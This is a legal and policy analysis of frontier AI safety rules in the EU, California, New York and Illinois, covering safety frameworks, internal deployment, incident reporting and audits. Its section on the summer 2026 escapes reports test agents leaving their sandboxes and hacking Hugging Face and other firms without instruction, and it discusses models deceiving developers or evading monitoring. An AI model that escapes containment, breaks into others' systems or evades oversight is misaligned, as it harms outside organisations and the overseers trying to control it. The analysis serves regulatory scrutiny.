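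If the company had instead set its lower tier at 40 points and its upper tier at 60, Heron's 35-point increase would reach neither, and the framework would require no safeguards against this danger. The AI Office would have grounds to object, because the Code requires a company's tiers to be "appropriate" and requires the company to justify how they keep the risk acceptable. But the Code contains no figure to cite, so officials would have to argue that 40 points was too lenient.

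### California's duties

California's SB 53 requires a large frontier developer to write a safety framework, publish it on its website and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company "approaches" ten topics, including the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, the safeguards it applies, its use of outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and how it reviews all this before deciding to release a model. Unlike the Code, the law doesn't require the company to justify a limit. The company must review the framework every year.

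A company must publish a transparency report on or before the day it releases a new frontier model or a substantially changed version of an old one. A smaller frontier developer's report can be very short, since it needs only basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments and their results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators took part. It can put all of this in the model card, which many developers already publish with a new model.

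The summaries cover assessments the company carried out under its own framework. The public will learn something about the result if the framework provides for a thorough uplift study, but a company whose framework provides for a short quiz has to summarise only that.

A company may also leave out information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. Some redactions are sensible, because a full account of Heron's virus tests might help someone who wants to cause harm. The company must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. The law doesn't require it to send the state an unredacted copy of the framework or the report, whereas in Europe the AI Office receives the whole framework.

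The law's ban on false statements makes the published documents more reliable. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models or how it manages that risk. A large developer also may not mislead people about whether it follows its framework. The ban doesn't apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances. The legislature added this exception to the bill and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly.

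The $1 million ceiling applies to each violation, and only the attorney general can sue to collect the penalty. For a company with $4 billion in annual revenue, $1 million is a little over two hours of revenue. Fines for several violations could add up, and a public lawsuit would probably hurt the company more than the fine. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller one that makes a false statement or fails to publish its basic report.

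### The same model in California

The company's 10-point limit would require it to treat Heron in California much as it did in Europe. If it released the model with the weak filters, it would break its own framework, and the attorney general could sue. A developer therefore has a legal duty to keep any firm promise in its framework, whereas the promises companies made before were voluntary.

The company could also change the promise. If a large developer materially alters its framework, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but SB 53 doesn't require it to give notice first. The company could raise its limit from 10 points to 40, release Heron without biological safeguards the next day, and publish the new limit up to four weeks later. SB 53 wouldn't make the release itself illegal, though the company would have to avoid misleading anyone in the meantime. Its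 transparency report would also have to summarise the test results, so readers might notice that Heron had more than doubled the novices' scores.

The company might argue that Heron's answers aren't a catastrophic risk in the legal sense, because the definition excludes information that is publicly available in substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model. That exclusion makes sense for a textbook fact. It is harder to apply to a model that collects scattered facts and corrects a beginner's mistakes, because the coaching isn't public even if each fact is. The law doesn't settle how a court should treat such coaching.

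California, like Europe, doesn't require anyone outside the company to approve the release. Unlike Europe, it also doesn't require anyone outside the company to find its limit appropriate.

### What New York and Illinois add

New York and Illinois copied most of California's text, including the ten topics. The main differences before release are these:

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
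| Framework required from | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| What the framework describes | How the developer "approaches" each topic | "In detail", how the developer "handles" each topic | How the developer "approaches" each topic |
| Statement filed with the state | None | Every two years, from January 2027 | Every year, from January 2027 |
| Yearly independent audit | No | No | From January 2028 |
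| Maximum penalty per violation | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |

New York's words "in detail" could be important because a company that must obey its own framework has a reason to keep it vague. A precise limit is easier to break than a promise to take "appropriate steps". The requirement in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) gives officials a basis for rejecting a framework made up of such promises. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services can also write rules to implement the act, and may consider requiring more reporting or publication. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes this authority as broad. That is true for information, but the act doesn't expressly authorise the office to set a maximum level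 of risk.

Both states forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. The statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact people, and neither act lets officials refuse it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

Illinois's larger addition is an annual audit, in which an independent auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with its duties, including the duty to follow its framework. Levi and colleagues describe this as a significant step beyond the other two states' laws. The audit addresses the danger that a company won't do what it promised. But the auditor doesn't have to judge whether the promise was good enough, so a company that openly set its limit at 40 points could release Heron without biological safeguards and still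 pass.

New York originally had a stricter rule. The version of the RAISE Act that the legislature passed in 2025 prohibited releasing models that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Its maximum penalties were $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. When Governor Hochul signed the bill that December, she objected that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity". The March 2026 amendment repealed the original text, including the prohibition.

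### Should companies set their own limits?

These laws require developers to assess catastrophic risks and follow their own frameworks, but the laws themselves set few limits on how much risk is acceptable. California, New York and Illinois set no such limit for releasing a model. The European Code doesn't either, but it requires a company to hold back a model that exceeds the company's own limit, and it lets officials question whether that limit is appropriate.

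The usual defence is that developers know more about their models than anyone else, and that methods change too fast for a legislature to follow. Ziosi and colleagues argue that lawmakers risk entrenching bad policies if they act too early and leaving people unprotected if they wait. They say SB 53 eases this dilemma by trusting companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, while public bodies check the companies' claims. Later laws can then draw on that evidence. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* similarly presents transparency as a way to learn what future rules should contain without halting the technology's development.

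Heron lends this defence some support. Nobody knows whether raising novices' scores by 10 points on a set of written questions would lead to one extra attack every thousand years or one every five. The answer depends on how well the questions reflect laboratory work, how many people want to attempt an attack, and where else they could get help. If a legislature had written a 10-point limit into law, the limit would have been a guess, and a company could have met it by choosing questions on which its model did badly. The people who built the test and watched volunteers use the model are more likely than a legislature to see such problems.

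But the defence doesn't separate measuring a risk from deciding how much of it to accept. Measuring how much Heron helps a novice takes technical skill, and the company probably has more of it than any agency. How much danger the public should accept in return for a better biology assistant is a political judgement, which a company's engineers have no special right to make. They also have a conflict of interest, because their employer earns nothing from a model it holds back, and a competitor may release a similar one first. Lawmakers could leave the measuring largely to companies and still decide for themselves how much risk is too much.

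In a paper opposing SB 53 as a model for federal law, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation argues against letting companies set their own limits. It says that nothing in the act would stop a large company from stating that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it considers them unimportant. That probably goes a little too far. SB 53 defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", and a court might well hold that a page announcing the absence of protocols was not a framework. The problem is more likely to be a framework that looks serious, with tests, a review committee and thresholds, but sets the thresholds so high that no model ever reaches them. A court would have little basis in the act for rejecting such a framework.

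The group also objects that SB 53 does not require a company to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it discovers in a model already on sale. That is true of the statute alone, but a company whose framework promises to act on such a discovery would have to keep or change that promise. The law therefore protects the public best against the companies that made the firmest promises, and those companies presumably needed the least supervision.

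These weaknesses would matter more in a federal law. California's legislature passes hundreds of bills a year and could strengthen SB 53 fairly quickly, but Congress can take years to amend a statute even when most members support the change. If a federal version also overrode state laws, states could no longer make up for its omissions. Americans for Responsible Innovation therefore wants federal agencies to have the power to set minimum standards, drawing on the best practices companies have already developed. The group quotes Governor Newsom, who signed SB 53, as admitting that the law "does a little, not enough".

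Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* reaches a similar conclusion, that SB 53 provides only "disclosure of intentions". It grades the act against ten principles of AI governance and finds partial alignment on three (security, transparency and cooperation), vague alignment on five, and none on data stewardship or explainability. It rates alignment on safety as vague, mainly because the act never prohibits the release of a model.

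The low grades partly reflect the choice of principles. SB 53 scores zero on data stewardship because it does not cover matters such as the origin of training data and intellectual property, which have little to do with preventing a mass-casualty attack. The phrase "disclosure of intentions" also understates the law, since a company that publishes its intentions must carry them out or face a penalty. The grade for safety is harder to dispute. A company can comply fully with SB 53 and still release a model that its own tests show to be dangerous, if its framework allows it.

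Brookings reports that Anthropic endorsed the final version of SB 53 and noted that its requirements largely matched what the company already did. Supporters can argue that the law turned good voluntary practice into a duty and extended it to less careful competitors. But the match also suggests that the law changed little about how at least one leading developer decides whether a model is safe to release.

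Lawmakers can limit risk without setting a fixed number. New York's original ban on unreasonable risk worked much like negligence law, in which courts decide whether someone took reasonable care without a statute that defines it for every activity. Hochul's objection was fair, because a company deciding whether to release Heron could not be sure what a judge would consider unreasonable. The European Code's standard, "appropriate", is similarly open, but the Code makes it easier to apply by requiring the company to set out its limits and its reasons before release. This seems the better design, because the company still does the technical work and officials can challenge a 40-point limit without having to prove that 10 points is correct.

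## Models used or tested inside the company

Most of developers' pre-release duties fall due close to the release date, when the company may already have been using the model for months. *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act* (Pistillo, 2025) gives the example of GPT-4, which OpenAI had available internally for six months before its public release.

Researchers use the term "internal deployment" for putting a model to work inside the company, for instance to write its software. This differs from testing a model to learn what it can do, although the two often overlap. European law may treat them differently.

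### Dangers that begin before release

A thief can copy a model's weights as soon as training has made them valuable. The copy lacks the filters, monitoring and access limits that the developer had planned for its customers. California requires large developers to describe how they secure unreleased weights, but doesn't require them to report a theft unless it leads to death or injury. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026) argues that developers should have to report the theft itself.

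An agent can do damage during a test. Testers may switch off a model's safeguards to find out the most it can do, so the model is least restricted while its developer still knows little about it.

A company can also use a new model to design and train the next one. Pistillo summarises the worry as rapid growth in AI capabilities that leaves people unable to understand, audit or control the resulting systems. This could happen entirely inside one company, before it sells either model.

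Arnold and Llerena expect developers to be the earliest and most sophisticated users of their own models. They also think the gap between internal and public models may grow, partly because some new abilities are dangerous as well as useful. A strict rule that covered only release could widen the gap, because a company whose model failed its assessment could keep it off the market and continue using it internally.

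### The escapes of summer 2026

On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own agents were responsible. OpenAI had been testing how well the agents, which ran on GPT-5.6 Sol and a powerful unreleased model, could carry out cyberattacks. Its researchers had turned off the filters that normally block such work and confined the agents to a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with no internet access.

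The agents got out of the sandbox, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face to get the test answers. Apparently nobody had told them to. Arnold and Llerena call this the first known autonomous cyber incident carried out by systems not yet available to the public. When they wrote later that month, outsiders didn't know how secure the sandbox had been, what instructions the agents had received or how long OpenAI took to notice. Those details matter because the escape would be more worrying if the sandbox had been well built.

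On 31 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had hacked into three other organisations during testing (Fortune, 2026). In September Google disclosed that one of its Gemini models had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, apparently treating them as part of the exercise, according to *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026). OpenAI's models had left a test environment in May and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software. Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute also announced serious containment failures, according to the Institute for Law & AI's news page (LawAI, 2026).

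None of these incidents came close to the legal definition of a catastrophe. The Hugging Face breach caused limited financial harm and no injuries, but it harmed a company that had no part in the test, and it happened before OpenAI had finished assessing what its model could do. A law that requires more testing for dangerous abilities will lead to more tests like this one, so it also needs to address how companies run them.

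### When the AI Act starts to apply

The EU's AI Act is modelled on product safety law, and much of its coverage depends on whether a company has supplied a model or system. Article 2(1)(a) applies the Act to providers that place a general-purpose model or an AI system "on the market" in the EU, or put an AI system "into service" there. An AI system is one or more models together with the software and connections that let people use the models or let the models act.

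The Act's definition of putting a system into service includes supplying it "for own use in the Union", but Article 2 has no such wording for models. A company that has only used a model itself can therefore argue that it has not placed the model on the market. On that view, it has none of the duties on systemic risk, because those duties apply to models rather than systems.

Other parts of the Act support this argument. Article 3(63) defines general-purpose models to exclude those used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Recital 97, in the Act's preamble, confirms that providers' duties for general-purpose models apply once the models are on the market.

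Pistillo of Apollo Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI systems, sets out the case for covering internal deployment. One argument is that a company can place a model on the market by using it in its own business. Under the Act, a company makes a model available if it supplies the model, even free of charge, for use on the EU market "in the course of a commercial activity". Another EU law defines commercial activity to include use in a trader's own business. Pistillo concedes that this reading stretches the ordinary meaning of the phrase and removes most of the difference between placing on the market and putting into service.

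The better argument also relies on Recital 97, which treats a model as being on the market if its provider builds it into the provider's own AI system and puts that system into service. A model can do little useful work in a company without tools and permissions, so almost any model that staff use will be part of a system. Putting that system into service for the company's own use would then make the model subject to the Act, including its duties on systemic risk.

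This argument has weaknesses. Recital 97 also excludes a model that its provider uses only for internal processes, if those processes aren't essential to supplying a product or service to others and the use doesn't affect people's rights. A tool that helps develop a company's next chatbot is arguably essential to its products, but the company could dispute that. In addition, a recital can help a court interpret an article but can't override it.

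Another difficulty is that a company's own use of a system counts as putting it into service only if that use is "in the Union". Suppose the San Francisco company that built Heron, the hypothetical model that is good at biology, trains a successor and gives it to all its engineers as a coding assistant. If some of them work in Dublin, the company has probably put a system into service in the EU, though it may avoid this by blocking access from Dublin. Even then, the Act covers foreign systems whose output people use in the EU, so sending code the assistant wrote to the Dublin office might be enough to bring the system back under the Act.

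### The exemptions for testing and research

OpenAI and Anthropic have a more direct defence, because the incidents happened during tests. Article 2(8) excludes "any research, testing or development activity" on a model or system before a provider places it on the market or puts it into service. Even Pistillo, who argues for covering internal deployment, accepts that work before any deployment arguably falls outside the Act, although it is unclear which activities this includes. On that reading, the Act would cover the Heron company's coding assistant once engineers in Dublin started to use it, but not the test the week before.

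Article 2(6) is narrower, exempting only models and systems that a company builds and uses "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development". A model intended for customers has at least one other purpose, so a company would struggle to claim this exemption for a commercial model that escaped during a safety test.

The Commission applies the duties more broadly before release. Its guidelines consider a model's lifecycle "to begin at the start of the large pre-training run", as quoted by PPC Land, a marketing news site. The duties continue through every later phase of development, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. The Commission told Soares that the duties to assess and reduce systemic risk, including loss of control, last until the model is retired.

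This view has good support. Providers must notify the Commission within two weeks when a model meets, or is expected to meet, the compute threshold, which a company can usually foresee long before release. In *Remarks by Executive Vice-President Virkkunen on the Action plan on Cybersecurity*, Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology chief, describes evaluation before a model enters the EU market as a requirement of the Act. In the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), signatories recognise that they should take appropriate measures during development, including before a model reaches the market. The Code's rule on unacceptable risk covers developing and using a model as well as selling it. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed the Code, but it is voluntary and can't extend the reach of the Act it interprets.

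Pistillo warns against confusing which models the Act covers with what a company must do about a covered model before its public release. The Commission's idea of a lifecycle applies mainly to the second question. Officials have a strong basis for examining how a company managed risks from the start of training if it eventually sells the model in Europe, but if it never sells or deploys the model, they first have to explain why the Act applies.

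The legality of a test in July might then depend on whether the company decides in October to sell the model. A company that found its model too dangerous to release would have a better legal defence than one that released it, even if both had run the same careless test. Lawmakers probably didn't intend this, but it can happen when legal duties depend on a model being put on the market.

The Commission's guidelines treat a provider's later work on a model as part of the same lifecycle, not as a new model. If an unreleased version came from the same pre-training run as a model already on sale in the EU, officials could therefore argue that the Act already covered it. They couldn't make that argument about a model from a new training run, which is more likely to have unfamiliar abilities.

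Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that lawyers have not agreed on how far the AI Office's powers extend to models that a company is still testing. Brando Benifei, a lead negotiator of the Act in the European Parliament, believes that the Office has the powers it needs but lacks resources and political backing. But the last power he lists is restricting or recalling dangerous models "placed on the EU market". Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that OpenAI had to report the Hugging Face incident under the Act, but that companies may not have to report future ones.

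The Commission seems to have a good case where a company already sells some version of the model in Europe, and a much weaker one where the model has existed only in a test environment. The Hugging Face incident involved both GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model, so a decision about it might not settle cases where every model in the test is unreleased.

### The first enforcement cases

Foo's *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* reports that the European Commission was in talks with both companies by 31 July. The Commission could not yet enforce the AI Act against them because the AI Office's powers began on 2 August. The Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), which came into force on 10 August, sets rules for using some of those powers. It covers how officials gain access to a model, open proceedings and hear a company's response.

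According to Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, both companies voluntarily handed over documents, but the AI Office reportedly found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Virkkunen said in October that such requests dealt with security, external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. The Commission also wanted to know more about the breaches and whether they had affected any EU-based organisations.

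Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that by early December the Commission was preparing formal investigations of both companies, which could open that month or in January. Officially, the Commission had only sent requests and was still assessing the replies. A company that breaks the rules can be fined up to 3% of its yearly sales.

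Bloomberg's sources said that the incidents could count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Under this theory, the Commission could focus on what a company did to foresee and limit the danger, without claiming a general power to supervise experiments. The companies could still argue that Article 2(8) exempts the research, including any risk assessment that went with it. The breaches also happened before 2 August. The duties already applied by then, but the companies may dispute whether the Commission can fine them for conduct before that date.

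A separate dispute concerns reporting. OpenAI told the AI Office about the Hugging Face breach but filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Act requires providers to report "serious incidents" without undue delay, but it doesn't make entirely clear how serious an incident has to be, so a company that wants to avoid attention has a reason to interpret the term narrowly.

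Even if the Commission wins, its decision will come long after the breaches. A fine might make developers build better sandboxes, but telling companies what a safe test requires would be more direct. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify which safeguards they could demand, and suggested restricting internet access until a company has fixed its safety problems. But OpenAI had already tried to keep its agents offline, so such a rule would also need to specify how well the barrier must work.

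### What California learns about internal use

California's SB 53 explicitly covers internal use, which avoids the argument over markets. A large developer's safety framework must cover how it assesses and manages catastrophic risk from using its own frontier models internally. The developer must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any such assessment every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it chooses.

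These summaries could give officials useful early warning. If the Heron company finished a successor in January and used it internally for six months before release, California could receive two summaries before the public knew anything about the model. They might describe a new ability to find software flaws, or a tendency to evade the company's monitoring. Summaries from several quarters might also show that a developer was relying increasingly on unreleased models.

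However, how much officials learn depends on what the company chooses to assess. The reporting duty covers a summary of "any" assessment, and the law sets no minimum standard for thoroughness. Arnold and Llerena point out that if risk assessments create reporting duties but have no mandatory content, a company has a reason to skip or weaken them. The company's duty to follow its own framework limits this only if the framework promises regular and specific assessments of internal use.

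The information may also not reach the people best able to act on it. Arnold and Llerena expect the federal government to lead on threats to national security, yet some state laws restrict what states can share from companies' assessments of internal use. A state emergency agency could learn that an unreleased model had remarkable hacking skills but be unable to pass the assessment to federal experts.

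The summaries also can't stop a dangerous test. SB 53 doesn't give the Office of Emergency Services the power to forbid one, and an agent can leave its sandbox between quarterly summaries. OpenAI's plan would probably have looked reasonable anyway, since the agents were supposed to have no internet access.

California's separate duty to report critical safety incidents might have told the state about the Hugging Face breach afterwards. The only category that could apply is the one for models that deceive their developer, and Arnold and Llerena doubt that the breach clearly meets its conditions:

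- The model must have used deceptive techniques against its developer. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but public accounts didn't show whether they tried to hide it.
- The deception must have happened outside a test designed to provoke it. This condition is arguably met, because OpenAI was testing hacking skills and didn't plan for an attack on a real company.
- The incident must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk. This is the hardest condition to meet, given the small losses and the absence of injuries.

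New York and Illinois define these incidents the same way. A developer therefore has to decide whether an event shows deception and greater danger before knowing whether to report it, even though the report is supposed to help officials answer those questions. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of events from which officials are likely to learn something, such as an unexpected ability or a failed safeguard. This would produce more reports about minor events, but the extra burden would be small because the current laws require little more than the date and a short summary.

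The European Commission can demand far more information than California, which receives only what the company has written. But the Commission may first have to prove that the AI Act applies to internal use, a problem California does not have.

### When AI does the research

The most difficult internal use to regulate is automated AI research, in which a company uses its models to design, train or improve later ones. In 2025 Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 could not fully do the job of an entry-level remote researcher, but that models with very good supporting software might not be far from that point. OpenAI announced the same year that it could have an automated "research intern" by September 2026 and a fully automated AI researcher by March 2028, according to Pistillo. Those dates are only targets, but they show that at least one leading developer plans to automate AI research.

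A company can automate its research gradually, so there is no clear moment at which a law based on release would apply. A model might first suggest experiments, then run them a few months later, and eventually people may only review a sample of the results. Each step may look like an ordinary improvement in office software. California's default schedule calls for quarterly summaries, so a company could take one of these steps between two of them.

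Automated research also fits poorly into California's definition of catastrophic risk, because a model doesn't hurt anyone just by doubling the speed of AI research. The danger may come from a successor, perhaps two or three generations later, that people understand poorly and can't control. A developer could therefore sincerely conclude that its research model posed no catastrophic risk, and its summary to the state would give little cause for concern.

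The European Code deals more directly with models used inside the company, listing the ability to automate AI research among the sources of systemic risk. In its model report, a company must describe how it has used the model, including in developing, overseeing or evaluating other models. It must also outline how it intends to develop the model further over the next six months, including with help from other AI systems. But companies write model reports for models they plan to release. If a company kept its best research model to itself, the AI Office might never receive a report on it.

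Such a company could also try to use the exemption for scientific research in Article 2(6). The Act doesn't define scientific research, but Recital 25 distinguishes it from research aimed at products. Pistillo looks for guidance in REACH, the EU's law on chemicals, which makes a similar distinction. Under REACH, scientific research takes place in controlled conditions and uses less than a tonne of a substance a year, while product research can extend to a pilot plant or full-scale production.

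Pistillo draws two tests from this, scale and purpose. Researchers who train a small model to behave deceptively in order to study deception would qualify as doing science, but a company that uses AI to improve the training process for its next commercial model would not.

Neither test is easy to apply. Scientific projects can be very large. The paper from one Large Hadron Collider experiment announcing the discovery of the Higgs boson had about 3,000 authors. Scientific research also has a broad meaning in the EU's data protection law, where it includes applied and privately funded work, and this helps companies that want a wide exemption. The purpose of research can change too. A model might discover a new way for machines to learn, which sounds like basic science, and the company might base its next product on it a year later.

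For today's general-purpose models, Pistillo's narrow reading of the exemption seems right. The same model usually writes software, answers customers and helps with research, so research isn't its sole purpose. But a company could train a separate model only for research and never sell it. That model would have the best claim to be exempt, even though it might influence the company's future systems more than anything the company sold.

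Legislators could close this gap by basing duties on what a company allows a model to do. To automate research, an AI system may need access to a lot of computing power, the company's code and even its safety and oversight systems. Engineers have to grant that access, so a law could require a risk assessment before they first let a model change the code that trains or monitors its successor. The draft SAFE AI Act, for example, would cover internal deployment.

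The burden of such a rule would depend on how often it applied. Developers change their internal models constantly, and a full assessment of every version would slow ordinary work, including safety research. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates frontier models, favours periodic reporting because companies would be less tempted to rush an assessment to meet a release date. Regular reports could cover routine changes, with a separate assessment whenever a model gained a major new permission.

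## How compliance is checked and what the record shows

Most of what regulators know about a frontier model comes from the company that built it. Under California's SB 53, no official routinely checks whether a developer has followed its own safety framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), expects enforcement to depend on media reports, whistleblower tips and the attorney general's suspicions. European officials have much stronger powers to investigate, but could not use them until August 2026.

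### Incident reports

SB 53 gives a frontier developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to California's Office of Emergency Services, according to the text on Counsel Stack, a legal database. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. New York will require incident reports within 72 hours once its act takes effect in January 2027.

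The European Code of Practice sets reporting deadlines that vary by type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach (including the theft of a model's weights), ten for a death, and fifteen for other serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment.

These deadlines don't help if the company never notices the incident. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes AI agents that hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. A developer with poor monitoring will discover fewer incidents and can therefore file fewer reports without missing a deadline.

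Other incidents fall outside the legal definition. California said that the Hugging Face breach of July 2026 did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). OpenAI, whose agents had carried out the breach, asked the state in August to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). In an order of 18 September, the governor asked officials to consider a definition that would cover a range of loss-of-control incidents. Their recommendations include wider incident reporting (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*), but they aren't law.

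Members of the public, presumably including the victim of a hack, can also report incidents to California, so the state may learn of an incident even if the developer doesn't report it. But the Office of Emergency Services has to review only developers' reports and can choose whether to review the others.

The reports are exempt from California's public records law. Officials may pass them to the legislature, the governor or the federal government after strongly considering the risks to trade secrets and security. Secrecy may make companies more candid, and it may keep someone from using a detailed account of a new attack to repeat it. But a journalist who learns of an incident can't look up whether the developer reported it.

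The public will get only a yearly summary with the companies' names removed. The first is due on 1 January 2027, according to the State of California's *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*. Until then, there is no official count of the incidents reported during the law's first year. The summary may have little detail, because so few companies build frontier models that a detailed description could reveal which company was involved.

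### What the AI Office can demand

Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the EU's AI Office can require a provider to hand over documents such as model reports and test results, even if the company hasn't reported anything. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) calls this power the foundation of the Act's enforcement, since officials can't judge compliance without reliable information. A provider that gives incomplete or misleading answers can be fined.

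The company still supplies the information, and officials have to know what to ask for. Suppose they request the final safety results for Heron, the hypothetical model that is good at biology. The company could answer truthfully by sending only the test in which Heron's filters worked, leaving out an earlier one in which testers got around them. Officials would have a better chance of finding the earlier test if they asked for every biological evaluation since training began.

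Under Article 92, the AI Office can itself evaluate a model if the documents aren't enough or if the Act's scientific panel warns of a systemic risk. It can appoint independent experts and demand access to the model, including its source code. Of these channels, only this one lets a public authority produce its own evidence about what a model does. Christoph warns that few independent evaluators are qualified to assess frontier models. The developer may also have replaced the model by the time they finish.

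The largest possible fine is 3% of a provider's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Heron's developer, with $4 billion in annual revenue, would face a maximum of $120 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. For Alphabet, Google's parent company, Christoph puts the maximum at more than €9 billion.

The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" with providers as "a first tool of choice". The AI Office had held such dialogues for a year before its powers began, and planned to continue and perhaps intensify them. Officials may use their formal powers when the dialogues aren't sufficient.

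This approach has practical advantages. A developer can discuss a half-finished safeguard more freely if it doesn't expect every admission to lead to a fine, and a small office can hold a meeting more easily than build a legal case. But outsiders don't take part, so they can't easily tell whether a company has changed anything. If the early dialogues produce only vague assurances, Christoph expects other providers to conclude that the AI Office wants to avoid confrontation. The AI Office's formal requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after the summer's breaches suggest it will go further when voluntary answers are inadequate.

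The AI Office may not have enough people to check compliance often. Pour Demain, a policy organisation, found the office's projected staffing and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Christoph describes the unit responsible for models with systemic risk as small but gives no current headcount. A proposed EU regulation, still under negotiation in May 2026, would also make the office supervise many products that providers build on their own models.

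The Commission's enforcement of its Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, gives some idea of how quickly the AI Office might act. The largest platforms' duties began in August 2023, and within months the Commission opened formal proceedings against X, formerly Twitter. None of the early proceedings led to a fine in the first year, though Christoph argues that platforms nevertheless began to take the law more seriously. The AI Office may well be slower, because the officials enforcing the Digital Services Act had more staff and years of experience with competition cases.

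### Outside auditors

An auditor can look for problems that a company has overlooked or would prefer not to report. An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual audits of whether developers followed their own safety protocols, according to the California State Assembly. The requirement would have started in 2030 to give the new AI auditing industry time to grow, but the final law left it out. No audit requirement is in force yet in any of the three states with frontier laws, though Illinois will require audits from 2028.

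In September 2026 Governor Newsom signed two laws that prepare for outside checks. SB 813 creates a framework for certifying "independent verification organizations", which will assess models for safety risks and recommend ways to reduce them. The state must publish the application criteria by 1 May 2027. AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. The governor's order requires officials to put AB 1405's main provisions in place by December 2027.

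Neither step adds an audit requirement to SB 53. The 2025 version of AB 1405 covered only audits that another state law requires, according to a California State Senate analysis, and SB 53 doesn't require any. California may therefore have registered auditors before its frontier developers have to hire one. The November recommendations would make independent testing and verification mandatory throughout training, development and deployment.

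Auditors also need a common standard to audit against. Without one, a company can choose an auditor with an undemanding method. In early 2026, Bengio and colleagues found that outside assessments of whether developers followed their frameworks remained limited, partly because little information was public and there were no standardised external audits.

An even greater danger is that the auditor gradually stops being independent. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) discusses the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes in 2018 and 2019. Boeing employees acting as representatives of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) had done much of the safety analysis that the FAA was supposed to oversee. When the agency's own engineers raised concerns, their managers overruled them. The aircraft had gone through official certification, but decades of trust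 between Boeing and the FAA had replaced much of the independent checking.

Barkett and colleagues conclude that AI evaluators should have funding that doesn't come from the companies they evaluate, access that doesn't depend on those companies' cooperation, and the power to publish their findings. They offer the US National Transportation Safety Board as a model, since it investigates accidents independently of both the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. An auditor that a developer selects and pays is in a weaker position, because it could lose the next contract if it writes a harsh report.

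### The White House accord

The federal government has taken a voluntary approach. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed a two-page accord on the safety of frontier models (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). Amazon and Microsoft, which have both signed the European Code, did not sign the accord.

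The accord asks each company to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, and to prevent them from hacking other systems. An internal team must check that these controls work, and an independent external auditor or evaluator must then assess them. A committee of independent board members receives the reports and is supposed to make sure the company fixes any problems.

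Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies agreed to deadlines for this on 3 December. By the end of December each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By the end of January 2027 it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim" to hold a meeting of the board committee.

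The auditor has no deadline for finishing, so a company could sign a contract on 31 December and receive its first report two years later. The auditor would also use standards the company wrote to check controls the company designed, and would report to the company's board.

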